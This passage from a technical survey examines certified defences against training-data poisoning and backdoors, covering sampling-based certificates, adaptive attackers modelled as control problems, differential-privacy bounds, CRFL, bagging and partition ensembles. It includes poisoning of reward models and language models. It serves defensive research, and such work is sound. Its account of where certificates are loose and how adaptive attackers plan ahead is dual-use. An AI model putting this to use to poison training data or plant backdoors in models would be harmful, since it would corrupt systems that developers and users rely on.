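Taheri and colleagues claim that the certificate holds for any poisoned fraction, and they tested fractions up to 100% to support this. But the fraction is an input to their algorithm, and they fix it before each experiment. It doesn't appear in the certificate because it is part of the sampling distribution.

Their figures seem to conflict with the claim. From backdoor runs with 10% of the samples poisoned, they certified 50% accuracy on CIFAR-10 at a radius of 0.04. The attack in *Adversarial Examples Make Strong Poisons* reduces accuracy to 6% with a radius of only 0.031, but it alters the whole training set. If both papers measure pixels on a scale from 0 to 1, the certificate can't hold for every fraction of poisoned samples.

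Sampling only runs with 100% of the data poisoned can miss attacks that poison a smaller fraction. A proof for the 100% case would cover those attacks, because an attacker who controls every sample can leave most of them unchanged, but the sampled runs include them only if the attack method happens to do this. For instance, adding the same small pattern to every image may do little harm, whereas adding it to images of a single class can create a backdoor.

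An attack method's effectiveness also depends on the fraction of the data that is poisoned. *Beyond Full Poisoning* (2024) presents an attack for partly poisoned data. The attack reduced accuracy by at least 20% more than earlier methods with 80% of the data poisoned and by at least 10% more with 40%, but was only competitive with them at 100%. The best attack at one fraction may therefore work poorly at another. A developer who doesn't know the fraction would need to vary both the fraction and the method, and ε would still be only an average over the chosen mixture.

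### Repeated tries at smaller radii

If a barrier fails validation, the algorithm reduces the radius and tries again. Each try is another chance for a bad barrier to pass by luck, so β needs a correction. With up to ten candidate radii, the chance that at least one bad barrier passes is at most ten times the chance for a single one. This correction lowers the confidence from 99.99% to 99.9%, or raises ε from 0.0051 to 0.0064 if the confidence is kept at 99.99%.

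Developers can avoid even this small penalty by fitting all the barriers first, then testing them from the smallest radius upwards and stopping at the first failure. The procedure can then certify a bad radius only if the first bad radius on the list passes its test, which happens with probability at most β.

A second effect, the loss of usable validation runs, can be larger. The detailed version of the algorithm draws these runs once, over the full range of radii, and reuses them at each try. Runs beyond the reduced radius provide no evidence about attacks within it. If only half of the 1,800 runs remain, ε doubles to 0.0102.

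The published curves interpolate between 10 or 20 accuracy thresholds, each with its own certified radius. In some plots, the measured accuracy falls below the certified accuracy, which should not happen if the certificate is valid. Taheri and colleagues attribute this to too few thresholds. In an MNIST example, the problem disappeared when they used 20 thresholds instead of 10.

### Sampling seeds instead of attacks

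Taheri and colleagues give three main reasons for preferring their approach. It needs no access to the model's internals, because the developer only has to run training and observe the parameters and the test accuracy. It gives one guarantee for the whole test set, while many other certificates cover one prediction at a time. It also works on ResNet-18, which has about 11 million parameters, whereas the integer program for a whole training run handled ten parameters.

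These advantages come from sampling, and a plain count of unsafe runs has them too. Methods that prove the barrier conditions over whole regions lose some of them. *Safety Certification for Stochastic Systems via Neural Barrier Functions* (2022) also trains its barrier on sampled points, but it bounds the barrier's values over a small box around each point. Covering a space of 11 million dimensions with such boxes is impossible in practice.

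Other statistical certificates sample only what the attacker does not choose. *Probably Approximately Global Robustness Certification* (2025) samples test inputs and runs a separate robustness check on each. The required number of samples does not depend on the input size or the learning algorithm. *PROSAC* tests a model on a calibration set, and its guarantee is intended to hold against the most effective attacks.

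For poisoning, the random seed is the natural thing to sample. A developer could draw 1,800 seeds and, for each one, use a reachability method to bound the damage from every attack within the budget. If all 1,800 pass, the developer can be 99.99% confident that at least 99.49% of seeds are safe against any such attack, including one designed for the particular seed.

The obstacle is again the time the proof takes for each seed. At the speeds Sosnin and colleagues reported for their 14-step experiment, 1,800 seeds on one machine would take about 68 days with the exact integer program, or one hour with interval arithmetic, which gives much wider bounds.

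## An attacker who watches the model and adapts

Testing against known attacks gives little evidence about a dynamic attacker, who sees how each poisoned sample changes the model before choosing the next one. Control theory studies how to steer dynamical systems, as this attacker does, and it can also bound how far any attacker can steer the training.

### Poisoning as a control problem

In *Online Data Poisoning Attacks* (Zhang, Zhu and Lessard, 2019), the attacker sees the current parameters and the incoming sample at each step, and replaces that sample with another. The penalty for each step is the size of the change plus a weighted measure of how far the model is from what the attacker wants. The attacker minimises the total penalty over the run, with the penalty at step t multiplied by γ^t for some γ below 1.

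The attacker knows the update map and the initial parameters but not the future data. One attacker that Zhang and colleagues built handles this with model predictive control. It estimates the data distribution from the samples seen so far, plans many steps ahead, carries out only the first step and then plans again. Another uses reinforcement learning to find a policy, which is a fixed rule for choosing the poisoned sample based on the current parameters and the incoming sample.

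In a synthetic test, the learner tracked the centres of two clusters at −1 and +1, starting from estimates of −2 and +2. The attacker wanted to pull the estimates out to −3 and +3. The table gives the total cost over 500 steps.

| Attacker | Total cost |
|---|---|
| No attack | 3,643 |
| Greedy: minimises the cost of the current step | 3,372 |
| Learned policy | 1,267 |
| Planning 100 steps ahead | 1,265 |
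| Clairvoyant: knows all future data | 1,256 |

The greedy attacker achieved 11% of the clairvoyant attacker's saving, and the planning attacker achieved more than 99%. The planning attacker first made large, heavily penalised changes to bring the estimates near the target, then needed only small ones to keep them there. Tests on ten combinations of real data and learner gave similar results. The greedy attack was only slightly better than no attack, while planning 80 steps ahead matched the clairvoyant attacker in all seven cases where Zhang and colleagues could run it.

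They also proved a limit on how much an attacker loses by not knowing the data distribution, but it is very loose. With γ = 0.99, as in the experiments, it is tighter than the trivial bound only if the total error in the estimated probabilities is below about 1%. For a dataset of 1,000 points, their theorem guarantees an error that small only after the attacker has observed about 14 million samples. In the experiments on real data, the attackers had 1,000 samples beforehand and often did almost as well as a clairvoyant attacker.

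The initial parameters matter in this formulation because, with γ = 0.99, the first 100 steps carry 63% of the total weight. These results concern particular attacks, so they give only a lower bound on the possible damage.

### The learner as a Markov chain

*Certifying Robustness to Adaptive Data Poisoning* (Bose, Udell and colleagues, 2024) derived an upper limit for mean estimation that holds for every adaptive attacker. A 2025 paper by Bose and colleagues extends this result to linear classifiers.

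Each training step uses one sample. The next parameters are

f(θ, clean sample) with probability 1 − ρ,
f(θ, z) with probability ρ,

where the attacker picks z from a permitted set after seeing θ and everything that came before. Unlike the attacker of Zhang and colleagues, this one pays nothing for a large change. It also has no budget to save for a better moment, because chance decides at each step whether the poisoned sample reaches the learner.

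If the attacker follows a fixed policy that depends only on θ, the parameters form a Markov chain, a random process whose next state depends only on the present one. Over many training steps, the distribution of θ usually converges to a stationary distribution, which a further step leaves unchanged. Bose and colleagues bound the average of a loss ℓ(θ) under this distribution, where ℓ measures the harm the attacker wants to cause.

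The problem is much simpler when only the long-run average matters. In a run of fixed length, the best attack depends on how many steps remain. For the long-run average, a policy that ignores the time can do as well as any other, and the initial parameters have no influence. One equation for the stationary distribution then replaces a separate calculation for every step.

### From policies to a linear program

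Searching over policies is hard because the stationary distribution depends on the policy in a complicated way. It is easier to search over the joint distribution of θ and z, which gives the probability that the parameters are at θ while the attacker submits z. For each θ, the probability of arriving there must equal the probability of being there. These balance equations are linear in the joint distribution, and so is the average loss. Finding the worst attacker is therefore a linear program, meaning that it maximises a linear quantity under linear constraints.

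A computer could solve an approximate version for a model with one parameter. Dividing the range of θ into 1,000 cells and allowing 100 values of z gives 100,000 unknowns and about 1,000 equations. But with 20 parameters, dividing each range into 1,000 would produce 10^60 cells.

Every linear program has a dual, a second problem in which each constraint receives a price, and any valid prices give an upper limit on the original maximum. Here the prices form a function V(θ), and the result is

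average loss ≤ max over θ and z of { ℓ(θ) + E[V(θ′)] − V(θ) },

where θ′ is the parameter vector after one step. V can represent damage that the attacker has prepared but not yet caused. A poisoned sample that costs the learner nothing now but moves θ to a more vulnerable place raises V, so the bound counts it immediately. That is how a condition on single steps can cover an attacker who plans far ahead.

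A short argument proves the bound without the dual. Call the maximum on the right-hand side C. Then at every step

ℓ(θ(t)) ≤ C + V(θ(t)) − E[V(θ(t+1))].

Averaging this over T steps cancels every V except the first and the last:

average loss over T steps ≤ C + (V(θ(0)) − E[V(θ(T))]) / T.

If V is bounded, the last term goes to zero as T grows. Any V gives a valid bound, though a poor choice gives a weak or infinite one. If a condition called strong duality holds, the bound can come arbitrarily close to the true worst case.

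### Mean estimation in full

Take the single-sample version of the running example, with a learning rate of 0.1 and ρ = 5%. The clean data have mean 0 and variance 1. In the threat model of Bose and colleagues, the attacker replaces a clean sample with any point within a distance δ = 10 of the true mean, rather than shifting the sample. The loss is the squared error θ².

They choose a quadratic V. By symmetry V(θ) = Aθ² is enough in this example. The average of θ′² after one step is

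E[θ′²] = 0.81θ² + 0.009zθ + 0.01·(0.05z² + 0.95).

The worst z is 10 if θ is positive and −10 if it is negative, so the quantity to maximise becomes

−(0.19A − 1)θ² + 0.09A|θ| + 0.0595A.

This has a finite maximum only if A exceeds 1/0.19, or about 5.26. The maximum is then

0.0595A + 0.002025A² / (0.19A − 1).

The bound is 0.88 with A = 6 and 0.82 with A = 10. The best choice, A = 7.31, gives 0.713, so by Markov's inequality the estimate is off by 2 or more at most 18% of the time.

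The same steps give a general formula. Write η for the learning rate, a for 1 − η, and M for ρδ² + (1 − ρ)v, where v is the clean variance. The certificate is x², where x is the positive solution of

(1 − a²)x² = 2aηρδ·x + η²M.

Without any attack, the average squared error is 0.053. If the attacker must fix all the poisoned samples in advance, the best plan is to submit 10 every time, which raises the error to 0.55. An attacker who sees θ can always push it away from the true mean, which raises the error to roughly 0.59. Watching the model therefore adds little here, unlike when the attacker has a budget for the whole dataset. Most of the gap between 0.55 and 0.713 comes from the quadratic form of V.

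The next table compares the best plan fixed in advance with the certificate after one change to the example.

| Change to the example | Error from poison fixed in advance | Certificate for any attacker |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.55 | 0.71 |
| ρ = 1% | 0.11 | 0.14 |
| ρ = 10% | 1.52 | 1.87 |
| δ = 20 | 2.05 | 2.64 |
| Learning rate 0.01 | 0.28 | 0.30 |
| Added noise of variance 1 | 0.60 | 0.79 |
| Regularisation σ = 1, true mean 0 | 0.22 | 0.28 |
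| Regularisation σ = 1, true mean 2 | 1.72 | 1.73 |

A smaller learning rate averages over more samples, which removes most of the scatter. It can't remove the steady shift of ρδ = 0.5, so neither figure can fall below 0.25.

Regularisation adds a penalty of ½σθ² to the loss, so every step also pulls the estimate towards zero. In the update rule, the factor 1 − η becomes 1 − η − ησ. The pull weakens the attack but also biases the estimate. The bias is harmless if the true mean is 0, and the certificate then falls to 0.28, but if the true mean is 2, the error is already 1.03 without any attack.

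Added noise, the defence that Bose and colleagues study for mean estimation, makes the certificate worse. The learner adds a random number to the sample at each step, and the variance of that number adds to M. This result doesn't depend on V being quadratic, because the most damage an attacker can still cause from θ is a convex function of θ in this problem, and noise with mean zero never lowers the average of a convex function. Noise does help in guarantees that compare the distributions of the final parameters.

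With several parameters, A becomes a matrix and V gains a linear term. Finding the best V is still a convex problem, so standard software can solve it. One block of the matrix in the paper's theorem has a sign error. No choice of A would meet the theorem's conditions as printed, but the derivation gives the correct sign.

### Linear classifiers

The second case is a linear classifier with labels y = ±1. It predicts the sign of θ·x, where x contains the input features, and trains on the hinge loss with regularisation. Only the product z = yx matters, and scaling keeps its length at 1 or less. The update is

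θ′ = (1 − ση)θ + ηz if θ·z ≤ 1,
θ′ = (1 − ση)θ otherwise.

The attacker wants a high hinge loss on some target data and can submit any z of length at most 1, including altered features, flipped labels and invented samples.

Regularisation makes a finite bound possible here. If θ starts with length at most 1/σ, its length after one step is at most (1 − ση)/σ + η, which equals 1/σ. The parameters therefore never leave the ball of radius 1/σ, and the hinge loss never exceeds 1 + 1/σ. As σ rises from 0.003 to 0.06, the range used in the experiments, this trivial limit falls from about 334 to about 18. A useful certificate has to be far lower.

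V is again quadratic, but the rule that switches the data term on and off complicates the maximisation. Bose and colleagues bound the case where the attacker's sample triggers the data term and the case where it does not, then use the larger bound. If the sample does not trigger the term, the attacker only dilutes the clean data, and training behaves on average like clean training with a learning rate of (1 − ρ)η and a regularisation strength of σ/(1 − ρ).

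Binary variables would indicate which clean samples trigger the data term. They relax these variables and their products with θ, as in linear relaxations of integer programs, so the certificate stays valid but may be loose. They outline an extension to more than two classes but do not test it.

### Tuning a defence by its certificate

A certificate that depends on the learning rate and other settings can help a developer choose them. Bose and colleagues pick the settings that minimise

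average over tuning tasks of (clean loss + κ · certificate),

where κ sets how much robustness counts. The tuning tasks stand in for future ones, because the developer of a model that learns from a stream of data rarely knows the data distribution in advance. A good average gives no guarantee for a new task, so the developer still needs a new certificate for it, which requires clean data from that task.

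For mean estimation in 20 dimensions, they tuned the shape and size of the added noise on 10 random normal distributions and tested the tuned noise on 50 others. They report that it gave much lower error under attack than training without a defence, across a range of learning rates and poisoned fractions.

This result is hard to reconcile with the paper's formula. Noise raises both the certificate and the clean loss, so the exact solution of the tuning problem is to add no noise. The paper's expression for the clean loss leaves out the scatter of the data, but the corrected expression also grows with the noise. One possible explanation is that the simulated attacker was not the best one, since noise can't reduce the damage from the best attacker.

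In the experiments with classifiers, Bose and colleagues instead tuned the learning rate and σ over a grid of 25 combinations. In the MNIST example, the tuning tasks were to distinguish 4 from 9, 5 from 8, 3 from 8 and 0 from 6, and the test task was to distinguish 1 from 7. They did the same with the image datasets FashionMNIST and CIFAR-10. A pretrained ResNet-18 turned each image into features, and the classifiers received only the 30 directions in which these features varied most. The certificates therefore cover poisoning of a small linear layer but not of the network below it.

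They computed certificates for poisoned fractions from 1% to 5% and ran three attacks. The first adjusts the poisoned sample in one large step to raise the attacker's loss, the second does so in several small steps, and the third flips a label. The loss under the strongest attack was always below the certificate, as it must be if the certificate is valid.

We can't tell from the gap between the two how loose the certificate is, because none of these attacks involves planning ahead. In the work of Zhang and colleagues, planning mattered enormously. However, their attacker was penalized for every change, which rewards early changes that help later. Planning may therefore matter less for an attacker who can use the full radius at every step without penalty. Running a planning attacker against the classifiers would narrow the gap from below.

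A further experiment used HelpSteer, a dataset of human ratings of language model answers. Developers use such ratings to train reward models, which they then use to improve a language model, so hostile raters could influence the resulting model. The reward model in this experiment was a linear model that used 30 features from the pretrained language model BERT to predict ratings for helpfulness and correctness. Poorly chosen settings led to higher certificates and more damage from actual attacks. This agreement supports using the certificate for tuning, where it must rank settings correctly but its values can be too high.

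### When the starting point matters again

The initial parameters can be ignored only if their influence fades during training. In mean estimation, it fades quickly at a learning rate of 0.1, but at 0.01, 61% of the starting value remains after 50 steps.

In a finite run of T steps, the starting point can add up to V(θ(0))/T to the average loss. If training in the example starts at θ = 3, the best quadratic V gives a bound on the average error of 1.92 over 50 steps, 0.84 over 500 steps and 0.73 over 5,000, compared with 0.713 in the limit. This average is the right measure for a service that people use while it learns.

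A developer who deploys only the final model can get a better result from the same calculation. If m(t) is the average of θ(t)², then

m(t+1) ≤ 0.81·m(t) + 0.09·√m(t) + 0.0595.

Starting from m(0) = 9, this gives at most 0.72 after 50 steps. The starting point's effect on the final model fades exponentially, but its effect on the average over the run fades only as 1/T.

The starting parameters can influence the linear classifiers for far longer. Regularisation multiplies this influence by 1 − ση at each step. With the largest values in the grid, the influence takes about 3,300 steps to fall to 37% of its original size, and with the smallest it takes about 6.7 million. The data terms may speed this up, but a certificate for the stationary state may not describe the early part of such a run.

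A chain's long-run behaviour can depend on where it starts. Suppose the loss has two valleys, and neither noise nor poison can move the parameters from one to the other. The chain then has a stationary distribution in each valley, and the linear program bases its bound on the worse one. The bound on the long-run average still holds for every starting point, but it may reflect a valley that a particular run never enters. Bose and colleagues rule out this dependence on the starting point by assuming that the chain is ergodic.

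That assumption is doubtful for deep networks trained from scratch, given the early sensitivity that Kwok and colleagues measured in ResNet-20. Developers also usually lower the learning rate during training, so the update map changes from step to step and the chain has no fixed stationary distribution. A bound for such a run needs a V that depends on the step number, as the time-dependent barriers do.

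## Changing the training procedure: clipping, noise and partitioned data

Adding noise made Bose and colleagues' mean-estimation certificate worse, but it can provide a different guarantee. With enough noise in every training step, any given outcome is about equally likely whether the training data is clean or poisoned, even for a deep network. A developer who can change the training procedure can also split the data among many models and have them vote, so that a few poisoned samples affect only a few votes.

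### From one noisy step to a whole run

Clipping shortens any sample's gradient that is longer than a chosen length G to that length. If the attacker controls a fraction ρ of each batch, replacing those samples can change the average gradient by at most 2Gρ, whatever the perturbation radius. In the mean-estimation example, G = 5 limits this change to 0.5. This equals the effect of moving one sample in 20 by 10, but the limit holds even if the attacker can submit any number.

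The developer then adds normally distributed noise with standard deviation σ to each coordinate of the average gradient. From the same θ(t), clean and poisoned training now lead to two normal distributions for θ(t+1), with the same spread and different centres. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures how easy it is to tell two distributions apart. It is the average logarithm of the ratio of their densities, over draws from one of them. If the average gradients differ by s, then

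KL = s² / (2σ²).

The learning rate cancels because it scales the shift and the noise alike.

The probability density of a whole trajectory is the density of its starting point times the density of each step given the past. Logarithms turn this product into a sum, so the divergences add up:

KL of the trajectories ≤ KL of the starting points + T · s² / (2σ²)

If both runs draw their initial parameters from the same distribution, the starting points add nothing to the bound, however wide that distribution is. The runs don't need the same seed, so the guarantee also covers retraining.

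The final parameters are the last entry of the trajectory. Discarding the other entries can't make the two distributions easier to tell apart, so the same bound holds for θ(T). By Pinsker's inequality, no event's probability then changes by more than √(KL/2). For any set S of parameter vectors,

|P(poisoned θ(T) ∈ S) − P(clean θ(T) ∈ S)| ≤ s√T / (2σ) ≤ Gρ√T / σ.

The limit grows in proportion to the poisoned fraction and with the square root of the number of steps. It has no curvature term, so it avoids the exponential growth of the drift bounds for deep networks. It also covers an attacker who watches training, as long as they can't predict future noise.

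### The running example, and the price of the noise

Suppose σ = 5 in the mean-estimation example, with δ = 10 and no clipping. Each step then adds 0.5² / (2 · 5²) = 0.005 to the divergence, for a total of 0.25 over 50 steps.

The final estimates are much harder to tell apart than the trajectories. The attack shifts the final estimate by 0.497, and the accumulated noise gives it a variance of 0.25 · (1 + 0.81 + … + 0.81^49), or 1.32. The divergence between the final distributions is therefore 0.497² / (2 · 1.32), about 0.094. It is smaller than the sum over steps because contraction shrinks the early shifts and later steps add more noise, whereas the sum counts every shift at full size.

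The table gives the limit on the change in any event's probability, in percentage points. The last column uses the exact formula for two normal distributions instead of Pinsker's inequality.

| Distributions compared | Steps | KL divergence | Limit from Pinsker | Exact limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole trajectories | 50 | 0.25 | 35 | 28 |
| Final estimates | 50 | 0.094 | 22 | 17 |
| Whole trajectories | 500 | 2.5 | none | 74 |
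| Final estimates | 500 | 0.095 | 22 | 17 |

The budget also matters because the divergence is quadratic in the shift. An attacker who knows the sample order and puts all 50 poisoned samples in the last three batches shifts their average gradients by 5, 10 and 10. This raises the sum from 0.25 to 4.5.

This protection adds more error than the attack does. Without noise, the worst attack causes a squared error of 0.25. With noise, the average squared error is 1.32 even when nobody attacks. Suppose the clean averages are all 0, training starts at 0, and an estimate is unsafe if it is off by 2 or more. Without noise, no permitted attack makes the estimate unsafe. With noise, 8% of clean runs end unsafe, a steady push raises this to 11%, and the best upper limit in the table is 25%.

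A deep network needs far more noise. If the attacker controls 1% of each batch for 10,000 steps, and the developer wants no probability to change by more than 10 percentage points, the formula requires σ = 10G. In a model with a million parameters, the noise vector at each step is then about 10,000 times as long as the longest possible average gradient.

### The differential-privacy route

Training with clipping and noise is the standard way to make deep learning differentially private. Differential privacy, with constants c and τ, limits how much changing one sample can alter the probability of any outcome. One poisoned sample is a tiny fraction of a large dataset, so moderate noise is enough to hide its effect.

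Ma, Zhu and Hsu (2019), in *Data Poisoning against Differentially-Private Learners*, extended this to groups. Their attacker may add, delete or alter up to k samples and knows the data, the learning algorithm and the noise distribution, but not the noise drawn. The attacker wants to make some non-negative cost small, for example the squared distance between the trained model and a model of the attacker's choice. Changing k samples one at a time applies the privacy guarantee k times, so if τ is zero,

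average cost after the attack ≥ e^(−kc) · average cost before it.

With c = 0.1, an attacker needs at least seven poisoned samples to halve the cost. If τ is positive, the attacker may be able to reduce the cost to zero.

Because of the exponential, this guarantee quickly becomes useless as the number of poisoned samples grows. In the earlier example with c = 0.5 and τ = 0.001, one poisoned sample could raise the share of bad runs from 1% to at most 1.75%. With five, the limit is 13.9%, and with nine it exceeds 100%.

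A single pair of constants discards much of what the developer knows about the noise. If the noise is normally distributed and just large enough for c = 0.5 and τ = 0.001, nine changed samples shift the centre of the distribution by at most nine times as much as one does. A direct calculation then limits the share of bad runs to about 35%. Saxena, Schuchardt and colleagues (2026), in *Provable Robustness against Backdoor Attacks via the Primal-Dual Perspective on Differential Privacy*, keep this information by using the smallest valid τ for every c, a function that researchers call the privacy profile. If there are two classes and the winner gets a share p of the votes over many noisy training runs, no permitted attack changes the result as long as

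e^(−c) · (p − τ(c)) > ½ for some c.

In the running example, suppose the vote decides whether the true mean is positive. For whole trajectories, the winning share must exceed 85% using Pinsker's inequality, 78% using the exact change in probability, and 76% using the full profile. A profile for the final estimates alone would lower the threshold to 67%, but computing it requires knowing the contraction.

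Profiles also let a developer combine noise in training with noise on the test input, which is necessary against a backdoor whose trigger appears in both the training data and the test input. Saxena and colleagues treat additions and deletions of samples separately, which tightens the guarantee further. In experiments on MNIST and CIFAR-10, they report better certificates than earlier work on private training.

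Real attacks may do less damage than these limits allow. Ma and colleagues used gradient-based searches to find samples that would harm two kinds of private learner. The attacks worked once they could change enough data, but their effect stayed below the theoretical limit. The searches may have missed stronger attacks, or the limit may be loose.

### CRFL: noise on the parameters of a shared model

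In federated learning, many clients keep their data and train copies of a shared model. A server averages their updates and sends the new model back. *CRFL* (Xie, Chen and colleagues, 2021) certifies this process against backdoors by having the server clip the whole parameter vector to a length W after averaging, then add normal noise with standard deviation σ to each parameter.

In the final round the server only clips. It then creates 1,000 noisy copies of the final model and predicts by taking a vote over their outputs.

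In their threat model, a clients attack together in a single round and train honestly in every other round. During the attack, a fraction ρ of the samples in each of their batches contains a backdoor of length δ. They also multiply their updates by a factor γ before sending them, so that these outweigh the honest ones. Each attacker takes m local steps with learning rate η and has weight p in the average. With Kδ again as the limit on how much such a change alters a sample's gradient, the final divergence satisfies

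KL ≤ 2 · (a · p · γ · m · η · ρ · K · δ / σ)² × (product over later rounds of 2Φ(W/σ) − 1).

The squared part is the divergence right after the attack. The proof assumes a smooth convex loss, so the differences between clean and poisoned local models grow only in proportion to the number of local steps. Doubling the number of attackers or the poisoned fraction quadruples the divergence and halves the backdoor length the method can certify.

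The product bounds how much of the attack's effect remains after later rounds. Xie and colleagues treat each round as a Markov kernel, a rule that maps the distribution of the parameters before the round to the distribution after it. Later rounds use clean data in both runs, so both distributions pass through the same kernel. After clipping, any two parameter vectors are at most 2W apart. Once noise is added to each, the probability of any event differs between the two resulting distributions by at most 2Φ(W/σ) − 1, and each round multiplies the remaining divergence by at most this factor.

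If W equals σ, the factor is 0.68, and ten rounds reduce the divergence to 2% of its original value. If W is 3σ, ten rounds reduce it only to 97%. The experiments used much larger ratios of W to σ. On MNIST, W was above 2 and σ was 0.01, so the factor was within 10^−8000 of 1. Xie and colleagues found that extra rounds did not increase the largest certified radius and attributed this to numerical problems in computing Φ. Exact arithmetic would not have helped, because a factor so close to 1 leaves the divergence almost unchanged over any realistic number of rounds.

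Noise large enough to make the factor useful would ruin the model. The paper's MNIST classifier has 7,840 weights, so noise with σ = W would be about 89 times as long as the longest permitted parameter vector.

Real training recovers from the attack. In their measurements, the distance between the clean and backdoored models shrank in the rounds after it. The clean gradients cause this recovery, but the kernel bound ignores them. In the running example, if the attacker poisons only the first of the 50 steps, contraction reduces the divergence from 0.005 to about 0.00000003. A kernel bound with |θ| clipped at 2 would still be almost 0.005.

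The smoothed model keeps its prediction if the divergence is below

−ln(1 − (√p₁ − √p₂)²),

where p₁ and p₂ are the vote shares of the two leading classes. With shares of 70% and 10%, this threshold is 0.32. With the default MNIST settings (one attacker among 20 clients, 5% poisoned samples and updates multiplied by 10), the formula then certifies backdoors up to length 1.3. The backdoor used in the experiments had length 0.1.

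Xie and colleagues tested logistic regression on MNIST, EMNIST (handwritten letters and digits) and a set of 1.8 million loans. More attackers, a higher poisoned fraction and a larger γ all reduced the certified radius, as the formula predicts. Adding clients increased it by reducing each attacker's weight. More training noise also increased the radius but lowered accuracy.

Several assumptions weaken these certificates:

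- The clean run used for comparison is hypothetical, and in it the same clients also multiply their clean updates by γ.
- The attackers changed labels as well as images, but the value of K in the experiments covers changes to images only.
- The formula for K assumes inputs of length at most 1. Pixel values between 0 and 1 allow an MNIST image a length of up to 28, so the radii are too large unless the images were scaled further.
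- The proof treats the clients' weights as fixed. One experiment used an aggregation rule that gives suspicious updates less weight, and its much larger certified radii therefore need a separate proof.

A further difficulty is that the votes come from noisy copies of one trained model, whereas the divergence bound averages over the noise of every round. The drift argument resolves this for a convex loss. If both runs receive the same noise and use the same clean batches after the attack, later rounds never increase the distance between them, so the bound holds with the product replaced by 1.

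### Noise on the data instead of the updates

The framework of Rose and Oprea randomises the training data and leaves the update map unchanged. For each model, it draws a bag of k samples from the training set, with or without replacement, and may add noise to their features and labels. It then trains the model on the bag with any learning algorithm. It repeats this many times and combines the models' predictions by vote. If the attacker may place a trigger in the test input, the framework adds noise there too.

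The certificate compares the bags drawn from the clean and poisoned datasets. Training only processes each bag further, so it can't make the two cases easier to tell apart. The initial parameters, learning rate and number of steps therefore don't appear in the bound.

Random bags are hard to compare because drawing k samples from n with replacement gives n^k possible bags. Rose and Oprea pair each clean bag with the poisoned bag that contains the same sample indices. Their theorem bounds the f-divergence between two mixtures with the same weights by the weighted average of the divergences between paired components. The f-divergences are a family of measures that includes the KL divergence and the largest change in any event's probability.

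Only the number j of poisoned samples in a bag matters for normal noise with standard deviation σ, so the sum has just k + 1 terms:

divergence ≤ Σ P(j poisoned samples in the bag) · d(δ√j / σ)

Here δ is a Euclidean radius, and P is a binomial probability that depends on k and the poisoned fraction. For the change in an event's probability, d(x) is 2Φ(x/2) − 1. If the test input contains a trigger of length u, then √(δ²j + u²) replaces δ√j.

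Suppose that 50 of 1,000 samples are poisoned and δ equals σ. With noise on the whole dataset and no bags, as in RAB, any class's vote share could change by up to 99.96 percentage points. Bags of 20 without noise reduce this limit to 64 points, the chance that a bag contains any poison. Bags and noise together reduce it to 29 points, so with two classes a winning share above 79% is safe. A trigger of the same length in the test input raises the limit to just over 50 points. This measure alone then can't certify even a unanimous vote, so a certificate needs other divergences from the family.

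The same theorem applies to single training steps. In the single-sample version of the mean-estimation example with σ = 5, the attacker shifts the gradient by 10 with probability 5%. The divergence per step is then at most 0.05 · 2 = 0.1. This bound is 20 times the 0.005 per step when every batch of 20 contains one poisoned sample.

Rose and Oprea turn divergences into a certificate by solving a small convex problem whose unknowns are the vote shares of the winner, the runner-up and all other classes after an attack. Hockey-stick divergences, a family that carries the same information as a privacy profile, give the tightest certificate available from the vote shares.

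The experiments used 10,000 trained models for MNIST and 1,000 for CIFAR-10. In telling the digits 1 and 7 apart under a backdoor attack, RAB's certified accuracy was trivial when more than 0.5% of the data was poisoned, while the new method's certified accuracy was still above 45% at 2%.

Limiting the size of each change helps only if the limit is small. On MNIST, a Euclidean radius of 1 allowed a much larger poisoned fraction than bagging alone, but at a radius of 2 the certificate was almost the same as for arbitrary changes. Bagging alone was more accurate when there was no attack. Adding noise to labels improved on bagging alone only in two-class tasks, because the label is the only direct information about the right answer.

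### Votes from separate shards

*Deep Partition Aggregation* (Levine and Feizi, 2020) trains a partition ensemble, which needs no noise. It divides the training set into disjoint parts, called shards, and trains one model on each. A hash function computes a number from each sample's content, and this number determines the sample's shard, so adding a sample never moves the others to a different shard.

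An inserted or deleted sample changes one shard. The models on all other shards train exactly as before and cast the same votes, because the training algorithm is deterministic once the developer fixes its seed. The proof assumes the attacker can freely choose the votes of the models trained on the changed shards, so it does not depend on how poison affects their training. It therefore needs no bound on the trajectory and works for any architecture, optimiser and number of steps.

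Let v₁ be the winner's number of votes and v₂ that of a rival. Each changed shard can take one vote from the winner and give it to the rival, which reduces the lead by two. The prediction is safe for up to

⌊(v₁ − v₂ − e) / 2⌋

changed shards, where e is 1 if the rival would win a tie and 0 otherwise. The smallest value over all rivals counts.

Suppose that 250 shards vote, with 140 votes for the winner, 60 for the strongest rival and 50 for the remaining classes together. If the winner wins ties, the prediction stays the same when up to 40 shards change, and hence under up to 40 insertions or deletions. Replacing a sample can change two shards, the one that held the old sample and the one that receives the new sample, so the guarantee covers only 20 replacements.

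Levine and Feizi certified at least half of the test images against more than 500 insertions on MNIST (about 0.8% of the training set), but against only nine on CIFAR-10 (about 0.02%). If an attack changes only labels, each model can also learn from all the images without their labels, while using labels only from its own shard.

*On Practical Aspects of Aggregation Defenses against Data Poisoning Attacks* (2023) points out that the basic guarantee covers a backdoor only if the trigger has no effect on a model trained on clean data. Saxena and colleagues remove this restriction by adding noise to the test input. If an attack changes 10 of 250 shards and the trigger's length is half the noise's standard deviation, a class's vote share can change by at most 23 percentage points, 4 from the shards and 19 from the trigger.

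Counting safe predictions one by one can also exaggerate the damage, because the attacker must choose one set of shards to corrupt for all test inputs. Suppose that five shards vote on three inputs with two classes. Shards 1, 2 and 3 are right on the first input, shards 3, 4 and 5 on the second, and shards 1, 2 and 4 on the third. Corrupting one shard can overturn any one of these predictions, but no single shard can overturn all three. *Towards Poisoning Robustness Certification for Natural Language Generation* (2026) applies a collective certificate, which takes this limit into account, to language models by treating each next-token choice as a classification.

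### What the methods cost

| Method | Models to train | Effect of more training steps | Main loss of accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clipping and noise in every step | One, or many for a vote | Limit grows with √T | Noise in every gradient |
| CRFL | One, plus 1,000 noisy copies | Later clean rounds help, though hardly at practical noise levels | Noise in the parameters |
| Rose and Oprea | 1,000 or 10,000 | None | Small bags and noisy data |
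| Partition ensemble | One per shard | None | Small shards |

The partition ensemble takes little computation to train because each sample appears in only one shard, so one pass through all the shards processes as much data as one pass through the original dataset. By comparison, 10,000 bags of 100 samples contain a million samples, about 17 times the MNIST training set. Both ensembles need more computation than a single model to make a prediction, because every model has to be run.

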